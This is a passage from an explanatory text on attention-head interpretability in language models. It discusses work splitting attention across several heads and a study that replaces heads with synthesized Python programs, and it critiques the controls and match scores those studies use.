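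If researchers select heads because they attend to names in biographies, the label "entity head" describes how those heads behave in biographies. The same heads may do something else in a dialogue, and removing them may damage abilities unrelated to names. A label that includes the feature pair is more informative, but it also needs testing on new inputs, as the years after 1986 show.

### Attention spread over several heads

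A head may also do only part of a job. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for one attention layer of an 18-layer model, which moves each feature according to a learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they allowed only one head per feature, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread some attention features over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of replacement and found that about 25% of its attention units were spread over several of the original heads.

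Both results depend on the replacement the researchers trained, so they don't show that the original model divides its work in the same way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) worked more directly, splitting the weight matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into simple components, each of which can extend over all the heads in a layer. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of query and key components, much like the sum over features.

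In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Earlier researchers would call it the previous-token head, but several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. One pair of components accounts for much of this behaviour in all these heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.

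Removing other query components made no visible difference, but this is a weak control because the component being tested is the largest in its matrix and matters on 96.7% of tokens, while most of the others matter on only a fraction of them. A stronger control would remove something equally large.

Verbs such as "is" and "seems" attend to an earlier "it" or "there", mainly in one head and partly in a second. This helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there is", but the main head often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. High attention from one word to another therefore doesn't show that the model has linked them correctly.

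Luger and colleagues say that no one has yet confirmed a case of attention spread over heads in a large language model. They count only behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour doesn't count, because it is visible in each head separately. But when several heads share a job, that is enough to make a ranking of single heads misleading.

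### Replacing attention with short programs

If people understand a head's attention pattern, they should be able to write it down as a rule and run the model with the rule instead. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automated this. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and asked it to write a short Python program that predicts the attention weights from the text alone. They measured the match by dividing the overlap between the real weights $A$ and the predicted ones $\hat{A}$ by their combined extent:

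$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

A perfect match scores 1. The researchers then replaced the heads' attention weights with the program's and ran the model, starting with the best-matched heads. They kept each head's value and output matrices, so the program determined where to attend and the head still determined what to copy.

Replacing a quarter of the heads in three language models (36 of 144 in GPT-2, 176 of 704 in TinyLlama and 168 of 672 in Llama 3.2 3B) increased perplexity by as little as 16% on average. A 16% increase means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 14%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with up to 30 to 40% of their heads replaced.

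These results could mean that the programs capture what the heads do, or that the models hardly need those heads. To distinguish the two, Hayes and colleagues also deleted the same heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. They infer that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which contribute little.

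The multiple-choice results are less informative. In GPT-2, deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half were gone, and in TinyLlama until roughly a third were gone. For these two models, the 30 to 40% figure is mostly evidence that the questions don't depend on those heads.

Using programs of the wrong type did far more damage than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. This shows that a head's attention pattern matters, but it doesn't show that the head normally moves useful information. A head that usually attends to the sink copies almost nothing from the text, and forcing it to attend elsewhere makes it add unwanted content.

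Programs may also outperform deletion in GPT-2 and Llama simply because later layers rely on the constant that a head copies from the first token. Deleting the head removes this constant, while a program that always attends to the first token keeps it. Mean ablation would be a better comparison than deletion because it would preserve the constant without any program.

The match scores are consistent with this explanation. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest according to the text. A program that gives all its attention to the first token has an IoU of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, even though it captures nothing about how the head responds to the text. The best programs for GPT-2 average 0.69 in the main text of the paper and 0.61 in its appendix. For a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, the best match is a program that attends mainly to the first token,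 but Hayes and colleagues don't report how well a single program of this kind would match every head.

The best program for a head was usually written for another head, in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. This suggests that the programs mostly describe patterns that many heads share. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple and that a substantial fraction of heads still score below 0.6.

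Each reading is probably right for some heads. The programs capture some of the attention patterns in GPT-2 and Llama, but they work best for regular patterns that depend little on meaning. A program that uses only the text would have trouble predicting that a head attends from "Ivory" to "a", because the head does so in response to a feature that an earlier head wrote there.
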